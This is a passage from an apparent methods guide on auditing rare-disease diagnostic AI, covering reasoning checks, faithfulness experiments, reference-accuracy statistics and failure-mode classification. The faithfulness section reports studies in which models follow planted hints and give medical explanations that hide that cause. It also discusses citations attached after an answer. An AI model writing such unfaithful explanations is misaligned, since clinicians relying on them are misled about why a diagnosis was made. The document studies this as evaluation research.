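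VeriDx covers only respiratory diseases, but reviewers can write a short profile for any disease in the same way. Here is part of one for OTC deficiency, applied to the output for the newborn who actually had CPS1 deficiency:

| Obligation | DeepRare's output | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Core features, such as high ammonia | The record lists high ammonia. | Satisfied |
| A urine orotic acid result that fits OTC deficiency | The input contains no result. | Unresolved |
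| Consideration of CPS1 deficiency as a mimic | None of the five suggestions names it. | Violated |

Clinicians can use the last row to identify the fault without knowing the confirmed diagnosis. This is a considerable advantage, because R-IDEA would give points for any reasonable alternative diagnoses, even a list of four that omits the most important one.

Cao and Chen tested the method on 188 complex cases in which the evidence arrived in three stages. The software corrected GPT-5.5's lists of diagnoses and tests along the way, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. The score for revising the diagnosis after new evidence rose from 0.30 to 0.68, for planning tests from 0.24 to 0.64, and for the final diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.71. Part of the gain in planning comes from the study's design, since the software adds the tests that guidelines recommend and the scoring rewards those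 tests. The gain in the final diagnosis is better evidence that the profiles contain useful checks. These scores measure how much the corrections helped GPT-5.5. An auditor would also want to know how often clinicians agree with the marks.

### The clinician audit in MERLIN-DDx

Clinicians can also judge models' reasoning directly. In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) built a training set of diagnostic reasoning from hospital admissions. A model wrote a rationale with its answer, software compared the answer with the patient's recorded diagnosis or an online medical encyclopedia, and the model tried again if the match was poor. To test whether this loop improved the reasoning, two clinicians on the research team reviewed rationales from 42 admissions. They saw each rationale beside the admission note, without knowing whether it came from the loop or a single attempt, or how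 the software had scored it.

The clinicians checked whether the patient's information supported the facts in each rationale and whether those facts supported the conclusion. A rationale was valid only if it passed both checks. They judged about 92% of the rationales for diagnoses valid and at least 95% grounded in the note. The model also wrote rationales for the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses, and only 67% of those supported the specific code. One likely reason is that a code can be more specific than the evidence at admission, as in the B12 example. The 67% is a rough figure because the sample was small and the two clinicians agreed only modestly on the coding rationales (kappa of 0.39).

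The loop made no measurable difference. Validity was 1.2 percentage points lower with it, for both diagnoses and codes, but the confidence intervals were wide. More surprisingly, the clinicians rated rationales that the software had rejected about as highly as those it had accepted. At the diagnosis stage, the software rejected an answer when the recorded diagnosis was not ranked first or second. The sample included only 11 such admissions, so a moderate difference could have been missed.

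The 92% is also much higher than the model's accuracy. Across the full test set, the same model, Qwen3-32B, put the recorded diagnosis first in only about half of admissions when it worked without the loop. The 42 audited admissions were not a random sample of that set, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Clinicians evidently judged many arguments for wrong diagnoses to be valid. They weren't necessarily mistaken, since the findings at admission often support several diseases. But asking only whether the facts support the diagnosis is too weak a test, and the form should also have clinicians judge whether the facts support it better than the main alternatives.

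### Testing whether the explanation is faithful

All the instruments described so far assess the written text. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to add a hint, remove a finding that the explanation cites, or alter the written reasoning before the model finishes, and then see whether the answer changes.

Tests that plant hints in prompts give the clearest results. As Jiang and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could steer general models towards an answer, while the models' explanations never mentioned those features. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also invented justifications when prompts contained no planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models.

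In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. In the explanations that left out the hint, a clinician would have found medical reasons for an answer that the model chose because of the hint.

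Removing evidence tests whether the reasons given in an explanation affected the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how much the model's explanations imply it does. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on MedQA, with a wide margin of uncertainty (0.18 to 0.77). On one example question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27.

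Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler measure. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and named the concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again:

Causal faithfulness score = concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ concepts cited

The average was 23% of concepts. It was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), and lower for models and questions with consistent answers. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

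There are more innocent explanations. An easy case may contain four findings that each point to the same disease, and a good clinician wouldn't change the diagnosis because one was missing. Hard questions also produce unstable answers. One of the six models gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so some of its answers would have changed even if the researchers had removed nothing. In the researchers' worked example, two of the three concepts that count as causes are "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". These are the model's own conclusions, not findings in the newborn's case, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed.

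Afolabi and colleagues had a similar result when they blanked out one reasoning step at a time. Blanking out a step changed the answer about 10% of the time. They also report that this helped more often than it hurt, but they based the rate of helpful changes only on the questions a model first got wrong, and each model had just 8 to 14 of those. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

In the broadest test so far, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined several methods, making 30 kinds of edit to medical questions and to models' written reasoning. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 models with public weights, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 73% of such edits.

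Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed, so leaving it unchanged was usually reasonable. The models failed when their reasoning didn't mention the new fact. When Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning, accuracy barely changed in most of the 14 models they tested. Asking for reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

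Written reasoning can affect a model's answer. Wu and colleagues found that 82 of 95 models did worse on clinical documents when they had to reason step by step.

The faithfulness experiments all used multiple-choice questions, many of which a model can answer from memory, and tested models older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026. A system that has to find a rare disease in retrieved documents may depend more on them. The percentages therefore don't carry over to such a system, but the hint results in particular are a good reason not to assume that its explanations are faithful.

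### Citations added after the answer

References can be unfaithful in the same way. Suppose a model diagnoses OTC deficiency because the newborn's findings resemble cases in its training data. The system then searches for "OTC deficiency high ammonia newborn", finds articles that describe high ammonia in OTC deficiency, and attaches them to the explanation. The references are real and support their claims, but none of them influenced the diagnosis, and the same search for CPS1 deficiency would have produced an equally good list.

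DeepRare's references can include documents it retrieved before making a tentative diagnosis and documents it retrieved during the self-check, when it looks up diseases it has already proposed.

Doctors routinely look things up after forming a suspicion, which is reasonable as long as a contrary source could still change the diagnosis. DeepRare's self-check at least allows for this, since the model can reject its candidate diagnoses and search again.

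An auditor with access to the system's logs can check whether each cited document reached the model before the diagnosis first appeared. If it arrived later, it can't have suggested the diagnosis, though it may have helped to confirm it. If it arrived earlier, the auditor can remove it and run the case again, repeatedly because outputs vary. If the system ranks OTC deficiency first in 18 of 20 ordinary runs and in 17 of 20 runs without the document, the document probably made little difference. A fall to 6 of 20 would show that it mattered. Another document may contain the same information, so the auditor may also need to remove every source on the disease at once.

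### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

Some would say that it doesn't matter to a clinician whether the explanation drove the AI's answer, because an argument is sound or unsound whatever its origin. If the explanation names a disease the clinician hadn't considered, cites an article that describes it and suggests a test that could confirm it, the clinician can check all of this and order the test. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but they accept that it may still help a reader audit the answer.

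This is right, but it assumes the clinician can see what the explanation leaves out. An explanation written to justify a fixed answer is likely to favour the findings that fit it. A clinician who relies on it for an overview of the case may never learn about the others, which is another reason to read the record first.

The stronger objection is that a sound explanation may not help predict how the system will diagnose the next patient. An explanation that cites a high ammonia level helps predict what the system will do when the ammonia is normal only if the diagnosis was based on the ammonia level and not on something else, such as a phrase in the referral letter. Auditors could find 200 explanations sound and still have little idea how the system would behave in a hospital with different referral letters. To find out, the team needs to know the system's accuracy on a representative sample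 and run some experiments of its own.

Two experiments would take fairly little effort. Referral letters often name a suspected diagnosis, which works much like a planted hint, so the team can run the same cases with the suspected diagnosis removed and again with a wrong one in its place. The team can also write matched pairs of cases that differ in one decisive finding. MamaBench includes 217 such pairs in maternal and child health. In the newborn's case, one version would include a high orotic acid result and the other a low one. A system that ranks OTC deficiency first in both is not using the result, even if its explanation cites it.

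## Calculating a reference accuracy score

After the reviewers have accepted or rejected each reference, the audit team has to turn their judgements into a score. The basic formula is:

Reference accuracy = references accepted ÷ references cited

The team also has to decide how to average over cases and reviewers, how to treat claims without references, and how to allow for faults that the reviewers missed. Any of these decisions can change the score by several points, and some can change it by much more.

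### DeepRare's 180 cases

Zhao and colleagues drew 180 cases at random from DeepRare's predictions and recruited ten rare-disease specialists, all associate chief physicians (a senior grade in Chinese hospitals). Three of them reviewed each case independently, for a total of 540 reviews, or an average of 54 per physician.

A physician accepted a reference if it was reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnostic decision. The score for a case was the mean of its three physicians' scores. Across cases, the mean score was 95.4% and the median was 100%. Physicians rejected references mainly because the web address did not exist or the source was irrelevant.

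The published account of the review doesn't include the total number of references. The five failed outputs in the supplement contain 40 references, an average of eight each. If that is typical, the physicians checked about 1,440 references and made about 4,300 separate judgements. Under the instructions for the final explanation, a single reference list covers all five suggested diagnoses, so the score is not specific to the diagnosis DeepRare ranked first.

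The horizontal axis of the histogram of case scores starts at 65%, so apparently no case scored much lower. The chart of scores by dataset labels only six of the eight datasets mentioned in the text. It leaves out MyGene2 and the largest dataset, DDD, which has 2,283 cases. The 180 cases divide evenly among six datasets but not eight, so the researchers may have drawn 30 from each of six. This is a guess, but if it's right, a dataset of 40 patients counted as much as one of 1,875.

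The 95.4% figure is the rate at which physicians accepted references, and the results section correctly calls it reference accuracy. The preprint's introduction calls it agreement with experts on "evidence factuality", and the abstract that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* calls it agreement on the reasoning chains. Both descriptions overstate what the physicians checked, and "agreement" also suggests a measure of how far the physicians agreed with each other.

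### The effect of wrong diagnoses on the score

DeepRare's average Recall@5 is 67.5%, so if the sample of 180 cases was typical, all five suggested diagnoses were wrong in about 58 of them. In that case, the reference accuracy score is too high for the physicians to have rejected most of the references given for wrong diagnoses.

A shortfall of 4.6% across 180 cases equals the complete reference lists of about eight cases. If every rejected reference came from the 58 failed outputs, those with five wrong diagnoses, the physicians would still have accepted about 86% of the references in those outputs. Some rejections probably fell on successful outputs, which would make the acceptance rate for failed outputs higher.

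This estimate depends little on how the researchers drew the sample. About 31% of the outputs would have had no correct diagnosis if the sample had included equal numbers from the six labelled datasets, or about 41% if the numbers had been in proportion to the datasets' sizes. The lowest possible acceptance rate for failed outputs is then between 85% and 89%.

The results by dataset also suggest that references for wrong diagnoses did not usually fail. Recall@5 was 85% on RAMEDIS, a set of metabolic cases, but only 39% on MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of hospital patients from Boston. If references for wrong diagnoses had usually failed, the reference accuracy score would be much lower on MIMIC-IV-Rare, but Zhao and colleagues report consistently high scores in all datasets.

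Their explanation that irrelevant references came from wrong diagnoses could be true of the few references the physicians rejected, but the physicians evidently accepted most of the references for wrong diagnoses.

The sample may not have been typical. The paper describes the cases as both complex and randomly sampled, and it doesn't report how many of the 180 diagnoses were correct. If nearly all were correct, the score would contain almost no information about the references for wrong diagnoses.

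If the sample was typical, a clinician can learn very little about the diagnosis from an acceptable reference. Before anyone checks, the chance that the right disease is among the five suggestions is 67.5%. On the assumption most favourable to DeepRare, that every rejection fell on a failed output, the chance after a randomly chosen reference passes is:

67.5% ÷ 95.4% ≈ 70.8%

The gain is about three percentage points at most. A rejected reference would be more informative, but rejections were rare.

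The hypophosphatasia output, with its four unrelated references, would presumably have scored close to zero. If none of the 180 cases in the sample scored below 65%, such outputs are probably uncommon, though that result is compatible with a true frequency of up to about 1.7%.

### Averaging over cases, references and reviewers

Suppose that reviewers accept 9 of 10 references in one case, 4 of 4 in another and 1 of 2 in a third. The team can summarize these results in at least three ways:

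| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over cases | (90% + 100% + 50%) ÷ 3 | 80% |
| Average over references | (9 + 4 + 1) ÷ (10 + 4 + 2) | 87.5% |
| Share of cases with no rejected reference | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |

*Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) introduced a test of how well language models cite facts from a database. It calls an average over answers "macro" and an average over all citations "micro". Zhao and colleagues used the macro average.

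The macro average estimates how good the reference list is for an average patient, while the micro average estimates the chance that a reference picked at random from all the cases is sound. The macro average seems the better main score for diagnoses, because patients with long reference lists shouldn't count for more than others. But it gives more weight to each reference in a short list. In the example, one bad reference out of two lowers the third case's score by 50 points, while one out of ten lowers the first case's score by only 10.

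The micro average, by contrast, gives more weight to cases with long reference lists, so a system that attaches thirty safe textbook references to its easy cases can score well despite performing poorly on the hard ones. DeepRare instructs its model to cite as many sources as possible, so list length could vary a good deal. If the macro and micro averages differ by more than a few points, the team should check whether the faults are in the long lists or the short ones.

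An output without references has no score, since the formula would divide by zero. The team should count these outputs separately and publish their number beside the score.

The share of cases with no rejected reference is the strictest of the three, and probably the closest to what a busy clinician wants to know. DeepRare's median of 100% means that at least half of the outputs had a perfect score. The histogram's vertical axis ends at 100 cases, so probably not many more than 100 outputs had one. If so, roughly 80 to 90 of the 180 outputs contained at least one reference that at least one physician rejected. This is compatible with an average of 95.4%, but it sounds much less reassuring.

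The team must also combine the judgements of several reviewers. In this invented example, three reviewers judge 100 references:

| Reviewers who reject the reference | Number of references |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| One | 8 |
| Two | 2 |
| Three | 2 |

The mean of all 300 judgements is 94%. The score is 96% if the majority decides, and 88% if a single objection is enough to reject a reference.

Zhao and colleagues took the mean, so a reference that one of the three physicians rejected lost only a third of its credit. If all references are weighted equally, 4.6% of the judgements were rejections. If the three physicians always rejected the same references, the score would have been 95.4% under any of these rules. If they never rejected the same ones, 13.8% of the references would have been rejected by one physician, and the score would have been 86.2% under a rule that one rejection was enough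 to fail a reference. The published mean can't distinguish these two situations, although they would call for different responses. In the first, developers could fix the small set of references that all three physicians rejected. In the second, the physicians would have had no shared idea of what makes a reference bad.

### Claims without references

Reference accuracy counts only the references a system chose to give. A claim without a reference has no effect on it.

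In each of DeepRare's printed outputs for two patients, only four of the five diagnoses have any reference, but reference accuracy would still be 100% if all the references given were sound. For the infant with mitochondrial complex IV deficiency, the second-ranked diagnosis is D-2-hydroxyglutaric aciduria, another inherited metabolic disorder. None of the five references concerns this disease, and according to the explanation, the retrieved database extracts did not cover it. For a patient with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease, the third-ranked diagnosis is polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries. It also has no reference, and its explanation includes a similar statement.

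Researchers who study citations therefore use two measures:

Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims that need a source

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) explains why both recall and precision are necessary. A system that cited every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall, because the right page would be among them, but very low precision.

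For diagnoses, the opposite problem is more likely, where precision is high but many claims have no source. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims that need a source and gives one citation for each of six. Five of these citations fully support their claims and the sixth is useless. Precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the system deleted the useless citation, precision would rise to 100%, but the reader would have no more evidence than before. If it kept only one of the five good citations, precision would still be 100%, but recall would fall to 10%. An automatic check that removes dead links, like DeepRare's, could raise reference accuracy in the same way.

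DeepRare's reference accuracy resembles precision but is more lenient, because the physicians compared each source with the diagnosis rather than with the particular claim that cites it, as they would to measure precision.

#### Partial support

The score needs a rule for citations that support only part of a statement. Wang and colleagues count a citation towards precision if it supports any part of the statement, but they count a statement towards recall only if its citations together support all of it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) uses a stricter rule for precision, counting a partly supporting citation only if the statement's citations together support the whole statement.

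The choice makes a large difference for DeepRare's three sentences about OTC deficiency, whose citations earned the grades partial, none and partial:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| References about OTC deficiency or a related disorder | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Precision, counting all partial support | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Precision, counting partial support only in fully supported sentences | 0 of 3 (0%) |
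| Recall | 0 of 3 (0%) |

How partial support is scored can affect the result of a whole audit because partial support is common. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Wührl and colleagues in which 62.4% of claims in medical fact-checking had partial support. An audit team should publish the number of references with each grade so that readers can apply a different scoring rule.

#### Which claims need a source

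Recall also depends on which claims belong in the denominator. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that common knowledge, such as the fact that humans can't fly, needs no citation. Nor do sentences that only introduce what follows. In an explanation of a diagnosis, claims about the patient's own findings don't need a published source either. Two of the eight claims about OTC deficiency describe the patient's findings, which leaves six that need references. If all six had perfect references, counting the two patient claims would reduce recall from 100% to 75%.

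Medical common knowledge is harder to define. A metabolic specialist may feel that the statement "OTC deficiency is a urea cycle disorder" needs no citation, but a general paediatrician might want one. It is safer to require a source for every claim about a disease, and to have two people mark the exceptions before they see which claims have citations.

#### Combining precision and recall

Some researchers combine the two measures into one, called F1:

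F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by citing almost nothing. But systems with similar F1 scores can still differ in ways that matter to a clinician. The table gives the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues found for three models when a search program supplied the references, along with the resulting F1 scores.

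| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.9% | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| UltraMedical | 62.3% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

GPT-4o was clearly the best of the three. The other two have almost the same F1 score, but UltraMedical's answers cite fewer irrelevant papers and contain more statements without full support. For a diagnosis, missing support for a decisive claim is probably worse than an extra irrelevant paper, so an audit should report precision and recall separately.

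### Confidence intervals when references share a case

A score from a sample needs a confidence interval. For a share p of n independent items, the usual 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

References in the same output are not independent. They come from the same searches and concern the same few diseases, and if the system misunderstands the patient, many of them may be bad at once.

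Suppose an audit covers 20 cases with 10 references each, and reviewers accept 180 of the 200 references. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and a confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. But if all 20 rejected references come from just two cases, the audit has in effect observed two bad outputs out of 20, which is much weaker evidence than 20 separate faults in 200 references.

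In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences, called the clustered standard error. Each reference has a value s, which is 1 if reviewers accepted it and 0 if they rejected it, and s̄ is the average:

Clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum includes every ordered pair of different references from the same case. If two references in a case are both better or both worse than average, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. The correction has little effect if references in the same case are no more alike than references from different cases, because the products roughly cancel out.

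In the example, each bad case has 90 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes (−0.9) × (−0.9), or 0.81. Each of the 18 good cases has 90 pairs that contribute 0.01. The sum is 162, and the clustered standard error is:

√(0.00045 + 162 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.067

The interval is now 90% plus or minus 13 points, about three times as wide as before. Twenty independent observations would give exactly the same interval, because the references in each case are either all accurate or all inaccurate.

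For the same reason, reviewing more cases is better than reviewing more references per case. If the team had reviewed two references from each of 100 cases, it would still have judged 200 references, but with the same perfect correlation, the margin would have been about 6 points instead of 13.

The interval in the example runs from 77% to 103%, but a score can't exceed 100%. Bootstrapping avoids this problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that draws whole clusters at random instead of single items. For an audit, the program would draw 20 cases from the 20 in the sample, with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep each case's references together, calculate the score, and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval, which is roughly 75% to 100% here. The method works for both micro and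 macro averages.

A third option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much scores vary between cases and within them. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), such a model gives the same correction as Miller's formula if references are equally correlated in every case. If the correlation varies, Miller's formula still estimates the right quantity, but the model uses a single correlation for all cases. The correlation probably varies in audits of diagnoses, since some lists contain one careless reference and others are bad throughout. Miller's formula or the bootstrap is therefore the safer default.

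None of these methods is reliable for a very small audit. If all 30 sampled cases have perfect references, both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though up to 10% of the system's outputs could contain a fault. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the standard intervals for samples of fewer than a few hundred items. It also simulates clustered questions, and for these it favours a Bayesian method that models the clusters. A team with 30 cases should ask a statistician to fit such a model, or at least avoid reporting a difference of a few percentage points between two systems as a finding.

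#### The interval for DeepRare

Zhao and colleagues averaged over cases, which accounts for the similarity between references in the same case. They don't publish the individual case scores, but the mean limits how wide the confidence interval could be. For 180 independent scores between 0% and 100% with a mean of 95.4%, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points, giving a margin of at most 3.1 points either way. If the lowest score was 65%, as the histogram suggests, the margin is at most 1.7 points. The sample was therefore large enough for a fairly precise average.

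The margin accounts only for the choice of cases. The same ten physicians made all the judgements, and with 54 reviews each, one very lenient physician would have affected nearly a third of the cases. A different ten physicians might have accepted 90% or 98%. Adding cases would not reduce this uncertainty. A team can give readers some idea of this uncertainty by publishing each reviewer's acceptance rate, if it assigned cases to reviewers at random. If the rates range from 85% to 100%, the choice of reviewers matters more than the choice of cases.

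### Agreement between reviewers

When reviewers accept nearly everything, they will agree most of the time even if they have no common standard. Suppose that two reviewers judge 100 references:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 91 | 4 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, so the raw agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement expected by chance:

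Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer accepted 95% of the references. Two people who accepted 95% at random would both accept a reference 90.25% of the time and both reject it 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is therefore:

(0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

By the usual standards, this is very poor. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance. It assumes that reviewers guess only on items that are hard to judge, and it takes a lopsided result as a sign that there were few of those. With an average acceptance rate p, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), which is 9.5% here, and AC1 is:

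(0.92 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.91

So the same 100 pairs of judgements give one value that most readers would call poor and another they would call excellent. The values differ because the reviewers rejected so few references. If they had both accepted 46 references, both rejected 46 and disagreed on 8, each rejecting 4 that the other accepted, the raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84.

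Statisticians often recommend AC1 for lopsided data because kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. This is reasonable if the purpose is to show that the overall acceptance rate would be similar with another reviewer. But the purpose of an audit is to find bad references, and here the two reviewers hardly ever found the same ones. A more direct measure is their agreement on rejections:

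2 × references both reject ÷ (rejections by the first + rejections by the second)

The reviewers rejected five references each but had only one rejection in common, so their agreement on rejections is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. When one reviewer rejected a reference, the other rejected it too only one time in five. Their agreement on acceptances, calculated the same way, is 96%. These two percentages are easier to understand than kappa or AC1. An audit should publish them with the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate any other statistic they prefer.

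Low agreement on rejections may mean that each reviewer is missing faults the other finds, or that they are applying different rules. For example, one may judge relevance to the AI's diagnosis and the other to the confirmed diagnosis. The team can usually identify the cause by storing the original judgements and then having the reviewers discuss the references they disagreed on. If they agree as soon as one of them points out the fault, the other had missed it, but if they still disagree, the instructions need to be clearer.

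The DeepRare preprint gives no inter-rater agreement for the references, and readers can't infer it from the 95.4% average. Fleiss's kappa is a suitable statistic for three reviewers. With that average, kappa would be 1 if the three physicians always rejected the same references, and about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, if no two of them ever rejected the same one. Raw agreement between pairs of physicians would be at least 91% in either case, so it would show almost nothing about whether they rejected the same references. The researchers presumably still have the individual judgements and could calculate agreement on rejections from them.

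### Correcting the score for missed faults

Reviewers miss some bad references and reject some good ones. If the team has added some references it knows are bad and others it knows are good, it can estimate how often reviewers make each mistake and adjust the score.

The observed rejections include bad references that the reviewers detected and sound ones that they rejected by mistake:

Observed rejection rate = true fault rate × detection rate + (1 − true fault rate) × false rejection rate

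Rearranging this gives the correction:

True fault rate = (observed rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (detection rate − false rejection rate)

Suppose that reviewers reject 5% of the references. They also reject 1% of the references known to be sound and detect 40% of the planted faults. The true fault rate is then:

(5% − 1%) ÷ (40% − 1%) ≈ 10%

If the reviewers check 1,000 references and 103 are faulty, they detect 41 of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 9 of the 897 sound ones. These 50 rejections are 5% of the total, so the reported reference accuracy would be 95%, but only about 90% of the references are sound.

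The team has to calculate the detection rate using the same rule as the score. If it rejects a reference whenever one of three reviewers objects, it needs the rate at which at least one of them detects a planted fault. If it averages individual judgements, as Zhao and colleagues did, it needs the average detection rate of individual reviewers.

The corrected figure is also less precise than the original. If the 40% comes from 8 of 20 planted faults, its 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61%. Over that interval, the true fault rate in the example falls from about 19% to 7%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other two rates. Using 100 planted faults would narrow that range to 8–13%. If the false rejection rate is higher than the observed rejection rate, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means that the true fault rate is close to zero or that the references used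 to measure false rejections weren't typical.

The correction for faults that reviewers miss should be calculated separately for each kind of fault. For example, reviewers might reject 1% of references as fabricated and 4% as unsupported, with no false rejections. If they detect 90% of planted fabrications but only 30% of planted unsupported claims, the corrected rates are 1.1% and 13.3%, a total of 14.4%. If the team planted equal numbers of both kinds and used the combined detection rate of 60%, it would estimate a total of only 8.3%, because most of the real faults are unsupported claims, which reviewers usually miss.

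Zhao and colleagues describe no planted faults, so nobody can correct DeepRare's score with confidence. The table shows how much the corrected score depends on the physicians' detection rate, assuming that they rejected 4.6% of all the references and 1% of the sound ones.

| Assumed detection rate | True fault rate | Corrected reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
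| 16% | 24% | 76% |

The last row uses the detection rate that Ashoo reports for junior clinicians, which is probably too pessimistic for senior specialists. The middle row is plausible, particularly if the physicians often relied on DeepRare's summaries instead of opening every source. If they wrongly rejected 3% of sound references, which is higher than the rate used in the table, a detection rate of 40% would give a fault rate of only 4.3%.

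These corrections apply only to faults under the physicians' rule. Under that rule, even a physician who read carefully might not have counted it as a fault when a source covered the right disease but didn't contain the claim it was cited for. To estimate how common such sources are, the researchers would have to grade the references again, claim by claim.

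## Classifying wrong diagnoses: the DeepRare failure study

Zhao and colleagues separately examined why DeepRare's diagnoses were wrong, which reference accuracy doesn't measure. They randomly selected 200 cases in which none of the system's five suggestions was the confirmed diagnosis. In all of them, DeepRare had worked from a list of the patient's findings, without genetic data. Three rare-disease specialists, each with ten years of clinical experience, independently reviewed every case and assigned it to a failure mode, a category describing how the diagnosis or its explanation went wrong.

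### The five failure modes

| Failure mode | Meaning | Cases | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning weighing error | The argument is logical, but it gives some findings too much weight and others too little. | 82 | 41.0% (34–48%) |
| Phenotypic mimic | The answer is the right kind of disease, but one that looks similar and has a different molecular cause. | 77 | 38.5% (32–45%) |
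| Etiologically associated diagnosis | The answer belongs to a different class of disease but involves a related disease process. | 31 | 15.5% (11–21%) |
| Reasoning factual error | The reasoning contains a fundamental error. | 5 | 2.5% (1–6%) |
| Evidence linking error | The system misuses information it has retrieved. | 5 | 2.5% (1–6%) |

The preprint's example of a weighing error matches the hypophosphatasia case, in which DeepRare gave more weight to a common antibody than to a blood result that pointed strongly to the true disease. The preprint's example of a mimic is Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which DeepRare confused with a disorder of the CTCF gene. The preprint gives no examples of the other three modes and describes factual and linking errors in only a few words.

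Weighing errors and mimics together make up 80% of the sample, but they differ by only five cases, which is too few to tell which is more common among all of DeepRare's failures. If the two were equally common, a gap at least that large would appear in about three out of four samples. Both are clearly more common than etiologically associated diagnoses, which are more common than factual or linking errors.

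The intervals account only for chance in sampling the cases, and the specialists' judgement adds uncertainty. The published counts total 200, so each case has one label, and the researchers must have combined the three verdicts by a vote or a discussion. With five categories, the three specialists could each have chosen a different one. The preprint doesn't report inter-rater agreement or explain how the researchers settled disagreements. Moving three cases from "weighing error" to "mimic" would reverse the order of the two largest categories.

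### Which failures the sample represents

Judging by the Recall@5 published for eight of the datasets, none of DeepRare's five suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in about 2,670 of 6,401 cases. About 43% of these failures came from MIMIC-IV-Rare, a set of Boston hospital patients, and 37% from DDD, a collection of genetic developmental disorders. A simple random sample of 200 failures would contain about 86 cases from MIMIC-IV-Rare, 74 from DDD and 40 from the other six datasets together.

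This mix probably affects the shares. DDD's 2,283 cases cover 2,150 diseases. Doctors may be able to tell many of these apart only by the gene involved, so mimics should be common in DDD. MIMIC-IV-Rare takes its findings from discharge summaries, which can include surgical complications and other irrelevant findings that a system can overweight. A children's genetics clinic and a general hospital could therefore see quite different failures from the same system. Zhao and colleagues don't break the five counts down by dataset.

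The study also leaves out cases in which the confirmed diagnosis ranked second to fifth. These near misses numbered about 790, or 23% of all outputs with a wrong first diagnosis. At Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, they made up 39%. A near miss misleads a clinician who acts on the first suggestion just as much as a complete miss does, but the causes may differ. In a near miss, the system lists the right disease but ranks it too low, and the ranking depends heavily on how the system weighs the findings. Including near misses might well have raised the share of weighing errors.

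### A CTCF disorder taken for Cornelia de Lange syndrome

CTCF-related disorder is a genetic condition that causes delayed development and intellectual disability. The patient in the supplement had 28 recorded findings, including a small head, thick eyebrows that met in the middle, a short upturned nose and poor growth before birth. DeepRare's first suggestion was Cornelia de Lange syndrome, another genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability, distinctive facial features and limb abnormalities. The reviewers called this "the most clinically astute prediction" from the findings and attributed the miss to the lack of a genetic test.

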